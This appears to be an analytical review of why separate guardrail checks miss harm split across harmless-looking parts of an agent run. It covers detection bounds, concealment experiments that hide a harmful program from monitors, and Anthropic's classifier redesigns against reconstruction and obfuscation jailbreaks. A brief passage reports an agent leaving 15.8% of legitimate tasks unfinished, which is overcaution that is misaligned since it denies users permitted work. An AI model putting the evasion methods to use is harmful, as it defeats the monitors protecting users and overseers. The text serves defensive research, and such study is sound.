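Software engineers have long known that two valid features of a program can behave badly when combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces this observation to research on feature interaction. Similarly, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents that each lack the means to reach a forbidden goal can reach it by pooling their abilities. Its counterexample, which the paper calls "intentionally minimal", needs only three capabilities and a goal that requires several of them at once. It shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that agents proven safe alone can be unsafe as a group.

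Unlike these proofs, which describe what combined components can do, the product-set result describes what separate checks can distinguish. It therefore applies even to a single agent whose abilities never change.

### Where the premises can fail

#### Checks that receive more context

Many guardrails now receive more than one item, which may seem to refute premise 1. The judge in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, receives the user's request and the source of each value in a tool call. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to read a file and pay the electricity bill described there. The account number and the amount, 156.90 euros, come from the file. The judge should allow the payment because the user asked for it, the values match the bill and the file contains no commands.

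Context makes the view larger, so fewer harmful runs satisfy premise 3. Premise 1 remains true because the verdict still depends only on the view. Whether context helps in a given case depends on which facts it adds. Most of Agent-Sentry's questions would probably get the same answers for the fraudulent supplier email as for the electricity bill. The user asked for invoices to be paid, the account in the call matches the email, and the email contains no commands. A judge might be more suspicious of an outside email than of the user's own file, but a genuine supplier's email also comes from outside. The judge would need the supplier record to distinguish the fraudulent email from a genuine one.

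#### Attacks that leave traces

Real attacks violate premise 3 more often than the other premises. Fraudulent emails can contain a misspelt address or a link that doesn't match its label, and a check on the email may catch them. That protection can be fragile because it depends on the attacker's mistakes. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as monitors of agents and found that many relied on words associated with danger. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, the openly available models lost much of their ability to intervene in time, although the hazards were the same.

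Several benchmarks show that runs of the kind in premise 3 can be built for realistic tasks:

- In 115 of 155 task pairs in which Zhao and Lin's agents had to consult further records or combine facts, the user's messages are identical, byte for byte, in the permitted and the forbidden version. No check on those messages alone could separate the two.
- Zhou and colleagues showed people single pages from their tasks. The readers flagged 2 of 144 pages found only in the harmful versions and 3 of 144 found only in the harmless ones.
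- *AgentHazard* (2026) divides harmful goals into ordinary-looking steps. No guard model in its tests flagged more than 5% of first steps, though detection improved when the models received several steps together.

The individual items in these tasks were designed to look harmless, so the results don't measure how common such runs are in practice. The argument's conclusion covers only runs that satisfy premise 3, and separate checks may still give a lot of protection to a company whose attackers are mostly careless.

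#### Operators who accept false alarms

An operator can also give up premise 4. The finance agent's developer could block every payment to an account that first appeared in an email. This would stop the fraud but also every genuine change of bank announced by email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that a defender who rejects claims an agent cannot verify will also reject the true ones.

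Suppose that each harmless run in the payment example has at least a 99% chance of passing. Each check then has at most a 1% chance of blocking its item. The fraudulent run has six items, so the chance that any check blocks it is at most 6%, and the fraud passes at least 94% of the time. If the operator tolerates false alarms in 10% of harmless runs, the fraud's minimum chance of passing falls to 40%. The calculation also applies to language-model judges that give different verdicts on the same input, and it doesn't assume that the checks fail independently.

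Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. Holding a payment for a day while somebody calls the supplier does little harm compared with losing 4,800 euros. The caller also learns a fact that wasn't available to any of the automatic checks. *A2AS* recommends human confirmation for sensitive values such as bank accounts, but warns that employees can't reliably verify invoice details at scale.

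Zhao and Lin's results, which are for agents rather than guardrails, give an idea of how much legitimate work can go undone when caution is applied across many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra avoided the prohibited action in 99.1% of runs where it should have held back, but it left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished.

### Layers that lack the same fact

Security engineers often respond to imperfect checks with *defence in depth*, the use of several layers so that one can catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%.

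Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates their joint miss rate if all the layers lack the same fact. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacks are payments that can be recognised as attacks only from the supplier record, and that none of the three layers receives this record. All three miss these 50. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the others, so each layer's overall miss rate is 10%. Almost none of the 950 get past all three layers, but all of the 50 do, so the joint miss rate is about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% predicted by multiplication.

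Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks miss the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. If referral to a person counts as a catch, two judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5% of the actions that should have been blocked. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. Combining judges from different vendors helped little.

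The misses of the rules and a judge overlapped much less. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the rules combined with one of the same judges missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang claims only that the test detected no correlation between these layers' misses, not that the layers are independent. Yang also could not determine how much of the overlap between judges came from cases that were hard for all of them. No attacker adapted to the checks during the test, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

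Using different kinds of check is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't help when none of the checks receives evidence of the harm. This test could not measure that limit because every layer received only the text of the proposed action. A pattern-matching rule and a language model may make different mistakes about text that contains evidence of harm. But if both receive only the finance agent's payment call, neither has evidence that the account is wrong, so both have to pass the fraud if they pass genuine payments to new accounts.

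A layer's individual score is also a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. When Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud-computing actions, the rules' miss rate fell by a fifth, but the additions caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed. Only the original rules caught cases that the judges missed. For the 50 payments in the worked example, a simple program that compared each account number with the supplier record would be more useful than a fourth classifier, even if the program missed every other kind of attack.

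## How much a check can detect from a partial view

In the payment example, every item in the fraudulent run looks exactly like an item in some harmless run, so separate checks can't detect the fraud. Real attacks usually differ at least slightly from harmless traffic. Fraudulent emails might be more urgent on average, for example, although many genuine ones are urgent too. Hu and Wang prove a limit on how many attacks a check can catch from differences like this. The limit depends on what the check receives, and a better classifier can't raise it.

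### The distance between attacks and harmless traffic

The limit uses *total variation distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a check receives only the tone of each email that announces a change of bank, and the tones occur in these proportions:

| Tone | Genuine emails | Fraudulent emails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 70% | 68% | −2 points |
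| Brisk | 25% | 24% | −1 point |
| Urgent | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

The distance is the sum of the positive differences, here 3 percentage points, or 0.03. The negative differences have the same total, ignoring the sign, because each column adds up to 100%. A distance of 0 means attacks and harmless items have identical proportions in the view, and 1 means they never look alike.

The distance for the same attack can differ between views. If the check received both the supplier's record and the new account number, the distance for these emails could be 1, because the number would match the record for every genuine change of bank and no fraudulent one.

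### The bound and its proof

Hu and Wang's bound applies to any check that judges a single item from a given view:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

At a distance of 0.03, a check that raises false alarms on 5% of harmless items can therefore catch at most 8% of attacks, however capable it is. In the email example, a check can reach that limit by flagging every urgent email. A much larger language model that received only the tone could do no better.

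To prove the bound, let φ(o) be the probability that the check flags an item that looks like o. For a check that always gives the same verdict on the same input, φ(o) is either 0 or 1. Let A(o) be the share of attacks that look like o, and B(o) the share of harmless items that do. Then:

- True positive rate = Σ φ(o)A(o)
- False positive rate = Σ φ(o)B(o)
- True positive rate − false positive rate = Σ φ(o)[A(o) − B(o)]

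When o is more common among harmless items, its term in the last sum is zero or negative, so dropping it can't make the sum smaller. In the remaining terms, φ(o) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can't make the sum smaller either. This leaves the sum of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance.

The proof holds however the check computes φ(o), so it covers fixed rules, trained classifiers and language-model judges, including judges whose verdicts vary at random.

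Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues derived the inequality earlier, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. They applied it to telling AI-written text from human writing, and noted that a detector can reach the limit by comparing how likely each text is under the two distributions. But the detector may not reach the limit at the false positive rate an operator wants. With the email figures, a company that tolerates only 1% false alarms can flag a fifth of the urgent emails and catch 1.6% of the frauds, although the bound allows 4%.

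The bound also limits AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + d − d²/2, where d is the distance. For a distance of 0.03, the limit is about 0.53. To catch 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, a check needs a view in which the distance is at least 0.89.

At a distance of zero, no check can do better than chance. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a case where this happens because an agent acts too early. It compares pairs of tasks that are identical until the agent reads one decisive fact. Before then, any monitor has an AUROC of 0.5, even one that can read the model's internal activity. The paper concludes that a safeguard has to fetch the fact before the agent acts. For the finance agent, this would mean looking up the supplier's record before every payment.

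### Harmless parts that still stand out

An attack can consist entirely of harmless parts and still be easy to detect. Hu and Wang therefore separate local benignness from the statistical condition in their bound. Let x₁ to x_K be the parts of an attack, v(xᵢ) what a check receives of part i, and C(x₁, ..., x_K) the whole that the parts form. Let h be 1 for something harmful and 0 for something harmless. The attack is *locally benign* for the view v if:

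- h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every part.
- h(C(x₁, ..., x_K)) = 1.

These conditions establish that the harm lies in the whole, but the parts can still look different from ordinary traffic. For instance, a harmless piece of computer code would stand out in a folder of business letters. The bound therefore uses a separate condition, *ε-local indistinguishability*, which requires the distance between attacks and harmless traffic to be at most ε at every position. A single-item check is severely limited only if the parts are harmless and ε is small.

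### Several checks that can each block a run

When any one of several checks can block a run, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is at most the sum of their individual chances, a rule known as the *union bound*. Each check flags an attack with a probability of at most its false positive rate plus the distance in its view. If αᵢ is the false positive rate of check i and dᵢ is its distance, the checks together can catch at most this share of attacks:

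(α₁ + d₁) + (α₂ + d₂) + ... + (α_K + d_K)

Five checks that each have a 1% false alarm rate and a distance of zero can therefore catch at most 5% of attacks together. If the distance for each check is 0.03, the limit rises to 20%.

Hu and Wang state the same limit in their appendix, where they call it a modest extension of the bound for one check. Their version applies one rule to every part, but the argument also holds if the checks use different rules. They add that the share of harmless runs blocked is at most the sum of the false positive rates. If false alarms on different parts are independent and equally likely, that share is exactly 1 − (1 − α)^K, or 4.9% for the five checks. The company would then block nearly as large a share of its harmless runs as the maximum share of attacks it could catch.

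Adding checks raises both the maximum detection rate and the share of harmless runs blocked. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the distance is zero, the 22 checks in a fully covered run with ten tool calls could catch at most 22% of attacks. They would also block about 20% of harmless runs if their false alarms were independent. Hu and Wang conclude that, without more evidence in each view, this arrangement catches more attacks mainly by raising more false alarms.

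The limit applies to the share of attacks caught, not to the difference between that share and the false positive rate for whole runs. Suppose that all five checks raise false alarms on the same 1% of harmless runs, but each flags a different 1% of attacks. Together they would block 1% of harmless runs and 5% of attacks, even though the distance in each view is zero. The pattern of alarms can therefore reflect a relation between items, but the checks together still can't catch more than 5% of attacks.

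An extra check with the same view helps little. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that another monitor helps a group tell more cases apart only if it can distinguish two cases that the existing monitors can't.

#### How real detectors compare with the limit

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how false alarms add up. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack or language model, so the 339 tool results were certain to be harmless. Fifteen prompt-injection detectors then scored these results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of them, and because one flag is enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest suspicion score to a message confirming a password change.

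Other detectors did much better, so the bound doesn't justify abandoning checks on single items. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style text, flagged none of the 339 harmless results. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on a similar set, it caught 82.2% of tool results that contained an attack. Under the bound, these rates imply a distance of roughly 0.81 or more for those attacks, which used openly worded instructions. Liu didn't test attackers who adapt to a particular detector, but expects them to lower these detection rates.

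On the same data and at the same false positive rate, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of attacks. It had caught 95.1% on BIPIA, another benchmark, but its training data included material from BIPIA. A poor result can therefore be due to the detector, even when its input contains plenty of evidence.

### What happened when researchers hid the harm in the whole

Hu and Wang's main experiments use Collaborative Shadows, a published attack on groups of agents. Three agents each write part of a report, and a final agent assembles the parts and runs the result. The attacker controls the parts, which together form a harmful program. Hu and Wang kept the program the same and changed only how much of it showed in each part.

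One check looked for a visible path along which data from an untrusted source reached a sensitive action. Its AUROC was 1.000 when the path was visible and 0.500 when it wasn't. A statistical check on single parts scored between 0.86 and 1.00 when the parts contained unusual-looking text, but 0.60 when they read like ordinary sentences.

A check on the assembled parts scored 1.000 at every level of concealment, but it relied on a marker that the researchers had planted, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The check also scored 0.857 in a control condition with nothing to assemble, possibly because the attack texts differed in length.

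For their AgentDojo test, the researchers used a detector they hadn't built, which comes with *AgentDojo* (2024). Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84 for crudely split attacks and about 0.50 for attacks in which every part was locally benign. Its average suspicion score was 0.046 for the locally benign parts and 0.049 for harmless results.

Joining the individually benign parts into one longer text also gave an AUROC of about 0.50. But a check that tested whether the parts could be grouped and ordered into a single whole scored 1.000. The researchers designed this check for the kind of attack they were testing, so its perfect score shows that the evidence was available but doesn't show that a general-purpose detector would have found it.

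#### Complete runs on four models

Hu and Wang also ran the Collaborative Shadows attacks from start to finish on four openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. They did 50 runs for each combination of model, attack and defence, and set the thresholds to allow 5% false alarms. The table gives the attack success rates across the four models.

| What each part reveals | Check on data paths | Check on single parts | Gate that reads the decoded whole |
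|---|---|---|---|
| A visible data path and unusual text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusual text only | 58–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 58–100% | 58–100% | 0% |

When each part of the attack was benign on its own, the attack succeeded in 58% of runs on Llama, 78% on the smallest Qwen model and 100% on the two larger Qwen models. These rates were the same with no defence. They measure how readily four fairly old models carried out the attack, so they don't predict the rate for a current product. The comparison between defences is more informative because it showed the same pattern on all four models.

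The gate in the last column received the decoded parts just before the final agent would have run the program. It blocked all 50 attacks on each model. With 50 runs per model, that result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

### Why a wider view may not help

For some attacks, judging items together can raise the distance from 0 to 1. Suppose that, in both permitted and forbidden runs, half of the supplier records list the old account and half list the new one, and payments also divide equally between the two accounts. Neither the record nor the payment alone then gives any evidence of whether a run is permitted. If the accounts always match in permitted runs and never match in forbidden ones, a check that receives both items can enforce the matching rule and separate the runs perfectly.

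Chakraborty and colleagues show that judging texts together can also strengthen weak evidence. At a distance of 0.1, a detector that receives one text can reach an AUROC of at most about 0.6. If it receives many independent texts from the same source, that limit rises towards 1. This works only if each text contains some evidence, because any number of independent texts at a distance of zero still have a combined distance of zero.

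Hu and Wang's next test shows that a check can miss an attack even when it receives all the parts. They gave several defences the full set of parts, each benign on its own, from 50 attacks on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with thresholds again set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Defence that received all the parts | Attacks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Monitor that read the parts undecoded | 0 |
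| Program that tried common decoding methods | 0 |
| Language model asked to reconstruct the hidden whole | 6 |
| Ready-made injection detector | 10 |
| Gate that knew the decoding method | 50 |

The monitor without decoding looked for signs of program code, but the hidden text contained almost none, so attacks scored 0.013, well below the alarm threshold of 0.061. In a repeat of this comparison with fresh runs on all four models, the monitor again blocked nothing. With a separate published method of hiding the parts, monitors without decoding blocked 0 of 50 attacks, while the gate that could decode the parts blocked all 50.

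The monitor failed here because it couldn't read the evidence in the undecoded parts. Those parts must contain at least as much evidence as the decoded version, since rewriting text by a fixed method can't increase the distance between attacks and harmless traffic. The bound for single parts therefore doesn't explain the failure. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a similar problem in monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Its *information gap* measures how badly a monitor predicts the model's output from the prompt and the reasoning, and the gap can be large when the reasoning has a hidden meaning. Using the model itself as the monitor closes the gap, although the text stays the same. A separate *elicitation error* arises when a monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew the output exactly, and a more capable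 monitor can reduce this error.

The language model's results show that the complete set contained some usable evidence. Before attempting a reconstruction, the model flagged 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless runs as suspicious, a 42-point gap that would be impossible if its input looked the same for both groups. But a company couldn't block a third of its legitimate work, and the model's reconstructions were little help in choosing which runs to stop. It sometimes produced code-like reconstructions from harmless text, and one of those scored higher than any it produced from an attack.

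In theory, a filter can receive everything and still have no practical way to tell whether it is harmful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, harmful prompts can look harmless to every filter that runs much faster than the model it protects.

Extra context can also make an existing detector less accurate. When Liu gave the detector Sheltron the user's request along with each tool result, its false positive rate on harmless AgentDojo results rose from 10.6% to 26.0%. The share of attacks it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. An ideal check could have ignored any information that didn't help. But Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe including the user's request with a tool result, so the lower accuracy may reflect a mismatch with its training.

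Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested how a wider view affects nine language models acting as judges. Their scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when somebody is free but not why they are busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and in another it is a confidential interview. The same times are free in both runs, but the assistant offers a different one in each. Either offer is acceptable alone, but the difference between them can reveal the private reason.

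When nine judges received these runs one step at a time, eight never blocked a step, and the ninth blocked one in 3 of 30 trials. When the judges received both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials, while Llama-4-Maverick detected it in only 17.

### What the experiments leave open

Hu and Wang measured AUROC in their tests rather than total variation distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* explains that total variation distance is very hard to measure for text because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A high AUROC proves that attacks and harmless items differ in the partial view, but an AUROC near 0.5 may just mean that this particular check missed the difference.

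Two of the paper's own results illustrate the problem. In a separate test, each part contained a visible piece of the program. The statistical check on single parts scored between 0.475 and 0.504, but a simple check for code scored 1.000 on the same parts. In another test, with two, three or five parts, the check on single parts blocked nothing and had an AUROC of 0.000, which means it ranked every attack below every harmless item. Reversing its scores would have separated the two groups perfectly, so the parts were distinguishable. The bound still holds, but these failures are not examples of it.

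The decoding gate is a *diagnostic ceiling*, a test of what would be possible with ideal access. The researchers told it which family of methods the attacker had used, which a real defender usually wouldn't know. So it can't serve as a product in its current form, and its perfect results don't measure what a deployable defence would achieve.

The researchers also built a monitor that needed no planted marker or attack examples. It learned from harmless runs and scored assembled text for signs of code. In tests where the code was visible after assembly, its average AUROC was 0.874, but it caught only 25% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 6% at a 1% rate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives another reason not to choose a check by AUROC alone: three language-model judges had nearly the same AUROC on AgentDojo, about 0.81, but differed visibly at low false positive rates.

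Searching for code would also work poorly in a company whose agents write software. When the harmless runs included real programming work, a check for code in the undecoded text scored 0.090, because it usually ranked the harmless code as more suspicious than the hidden attack. The decoding gate still scored 1.000.

Nearly all these experiments used three parts, a single run and a harmful program. A program is unusually easy to monitor because it has a recognisable structure and runs at a definite moment. The monitor that looked for code had an AUROC of 0.956 for a program, but only 0.406 in a small test with a harmful instruction in ordinary language. Hu and Wang leave harm expressed in ordinary language as an unsolved problem. The fraudulent payment is closer to that case than to a harmful program, because no part of it contains code. It is easier to detect in one respect, since the company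 already knows which two account numbers to compare.

### High scores from the wrong evidence

A benchmark can make a weak check look strong if its attacks and harmless runs differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Hu and Wang found an example in R-Judge, a collection of agent runs labeled for safety. A classifier given only the length of each run reached an AUROC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier that read the full content. When Hu and Wang made attacks the same length as harmless runs, a detector that relied on length fell to 0.500, which is chance level.

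The high score proves a large distance between the two groups in the benchmark, but that distance may disappear in real use because an attacker can change the length of a run without making it less harmful. Researchers still use R-Judge. *TRACE* (2026), for example, uses it as one of three benchmarks for a system that monitors long agent runs.

The choice of score can hide a second weakness. R-Judge's main measure is *F1*, which combines the share of unsafe runs that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that F1 gives no explicit credit for passing safe runs. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) gives an example from a different benchmark, in which 525 of 731 steps are unsafe. A check that flags every step gets an F1 of 0.836, even though its true and false positive rates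 are both 100% and it provides no information about which steps are unsafe.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also found a shortcut like R-Judge's in LinuxArena, a benchmark of agents working on live computer systems. In a sample of 70 attacks and 200 honest runs, the number of actions alone separated attacks from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.947. But a successful check doesn't necessarily rely on a shortcut in the data. Average command length also separated the two, with an AUROC of 0.905, so the researchers compared runs with commands of similar length. In those comparisons, the AUROC for length fell to 0.607, while a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 still reached 0.896.

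## Judging a reply together with the request that led to it

Benchmarks don't show whether a joint check would help in a real product. The best documented case is from Anthropic, which guarded its Claude models with separate checks on requests and replies, found attacks that exploited the separation, and replaced the two checks with a single check on both together. It paid people to try to break the old and new versions, and it measured refusals on real traffic.

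### One classifier for requests, another for replies

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, which was meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to reveal what its developer has trained it to withhold. In this case, that was information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics in ordinary language. A language model used the list to write training examples, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them.

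The input classifier read the whole prompt, while the output classifier read only the reply. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each token the output classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the reply.

The researchers worried most about *universal* jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a field, because somebody without expertise would need many reliable answers to build a weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. One entry in the last two days was a universal jailbreak. Some of the most successful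 strategies disguised the text to get it past the output classifier.

Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They trained the input classifier to block requests that would make the reply unintelligible to anyone who had not read the request. The input check therefore had to make up for the output check's missing context before there was any reply to judge. This works only if such requests can be recognised on their own and honest users rarely make them.

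*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that still got through. In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker scatters a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble it. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so thoroughly that it makes no sense without the request.

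Only some of these attacks are cross-checkpoint harm in the strict sense. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguises can be understood from the reply alone, so a better output classifier might catch them. The attacks also make the model less capable: on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Wrong answers are little use to an attacker who can't check them, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

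### The exchange classifier

The replacement is an *exchange classifier*, which scores the reply in the context of the request. It first scores the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. While the model writes, the classifier scores the reply in batches of tokens, using the whole conversation each time. The software saves the classifier's computations for earlier text, so it doesn't have to repeat them for every batch. If the score passes the threshold, the reply stops.

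Cunningham and colleagues expected judging the reply and request together to help against both attacks. A scattered request often becomes recognisable when the model starts to reassemble it in its reply, and a disguised reply is easier to recognise next to the request that set up the disguise.

The new check needed no special training. The researchers gave their standard input classifier the reply as well. But extra context doesn't always help. The detector Sheltron became less accurate when Liu added the user's request to its input.

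To compare the two designs, Anthropic used *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants got eight forbidden questions and a reward that grew with the number their attack could get the system to answer. The researchers counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, as graded by language models. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

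### Making the joint check cheap

The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the separate pair, because a larger language model now read the replies. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation with a *cascade*, in which a classifier about a third of the size read every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them to a stronger one, which decided whether to refuse. A false alarm in the first stage added some computation but didn't cause a refusal, so the researchers could set that stage's threshold low.

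This version used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which would have cut computation by a factor of three on its own. The cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The first stage now used 77% of the computation because it still processed everything.

The final version replaces that first stage with a *linear probe*. When a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model has already processed the request, so its activations during the reply depend on both the request and the reply. The probe can therefore score the two together without a second model having to read the text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about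 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores over the whole text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this design as a baseline for Google's models. A check that runs during the reply can't use that average, because the full text doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's probe uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, so one odd token is unlikely to stop a reply but a run of suspicious ones can.

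Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, since half the examples that contain it carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each token by

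wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the smoothed score at token t and the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The harmless paragraph then has almost no effect on the error, and the probe can give it a low score. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight for the same reason, so training penalises false alarms heavily.

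In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and forwards about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The software then adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. Both scores come from the whole exchange. If each came from a different item, adding them couldn't enforce a matching rule.

The combination caught more attacks than either part alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes. Yang found a similar result when combining fixed rules with a language-model judge.

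| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computation, with separate classifiers as 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

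According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the computation of the model it guards, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that figure was an increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table, and slightly higher than that of the plain exchange classifier. Some of the refused requests were presumably real attacks, in which case the false positive rate is below 0.05%.

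### How much the red-teaming proves

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

The evidence that judging the request and reply together caused the improvement is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt with the exchange classifier (the rates in the table give 2.1), but this is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If both designs were equally hard to break and the discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 25% chance of finding 2 or fewer of the 15 in the exchange classifier. Across all three systems that judge whole exchanges, red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which lowers the corresponding chance to about 4%. But the later systems also used newer classifiers, and their red-teamers faced partly different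 questions and different prize rules.

The first comparison has two other weaknesses. The exchange design used a larger language model to check the replies, so some of the gain may be due to the model's size. The two designs also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate pair. Cunningham and colleagues think this second difference matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A cleaner test would have run the same classifier on the reply with and without the request.

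Anthropic also ran these tests itself, choosing the questions, setting the rewards and designing the grading. The people it paid may not have been the most capable attackers. Expert red-teamers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Later tests

Automated attacks have since become more important. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an automated method for finding jailbreaks. The method found universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI uses for GPT-5. This is independent evidence that determined attackers can defeat classifiers like these, but it doesn't compare joint checks with separate ones.

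Anthropic's later results support this. An October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap compares an automated red-teaming system with the best human entries from its reward programmes between April and September, across eight questions and three generations of its classifiers against biological weapons. The automated system did better in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, and it took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Hours of human testing without a universal jailbreak are therefore less reassuring than they were in January.

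Another episode shows that a high success rate can apply to only one technique, which the developer already knew about. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported bypass method. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks that method in over 99% of cases.

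Outside testers may get fewer chances to check such claims. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst failure on record, a coverage gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use switched off blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted many of them poorly. Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Judging each reply together with its request would not have helped,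 because these exchanges never reached the classifiers.

### From an exchange to an agent's run

Checking the request and reply together covers all the evidence in a chat, including how the two relate, but much of the evidence in an agent's run can be in the steps between the user's request and the final answer. For the finance agent, a check on only the request and final answer would include neither account number, and it would run after the money had been sent.

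A run also contains text from third parties. In the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, the user was the attacker, but the finance agent's user is honest. A classifier for agents needs a record of who wrote each part of the context, because an instruction that is legitimate from the user may be an attack when it arrives in an email.

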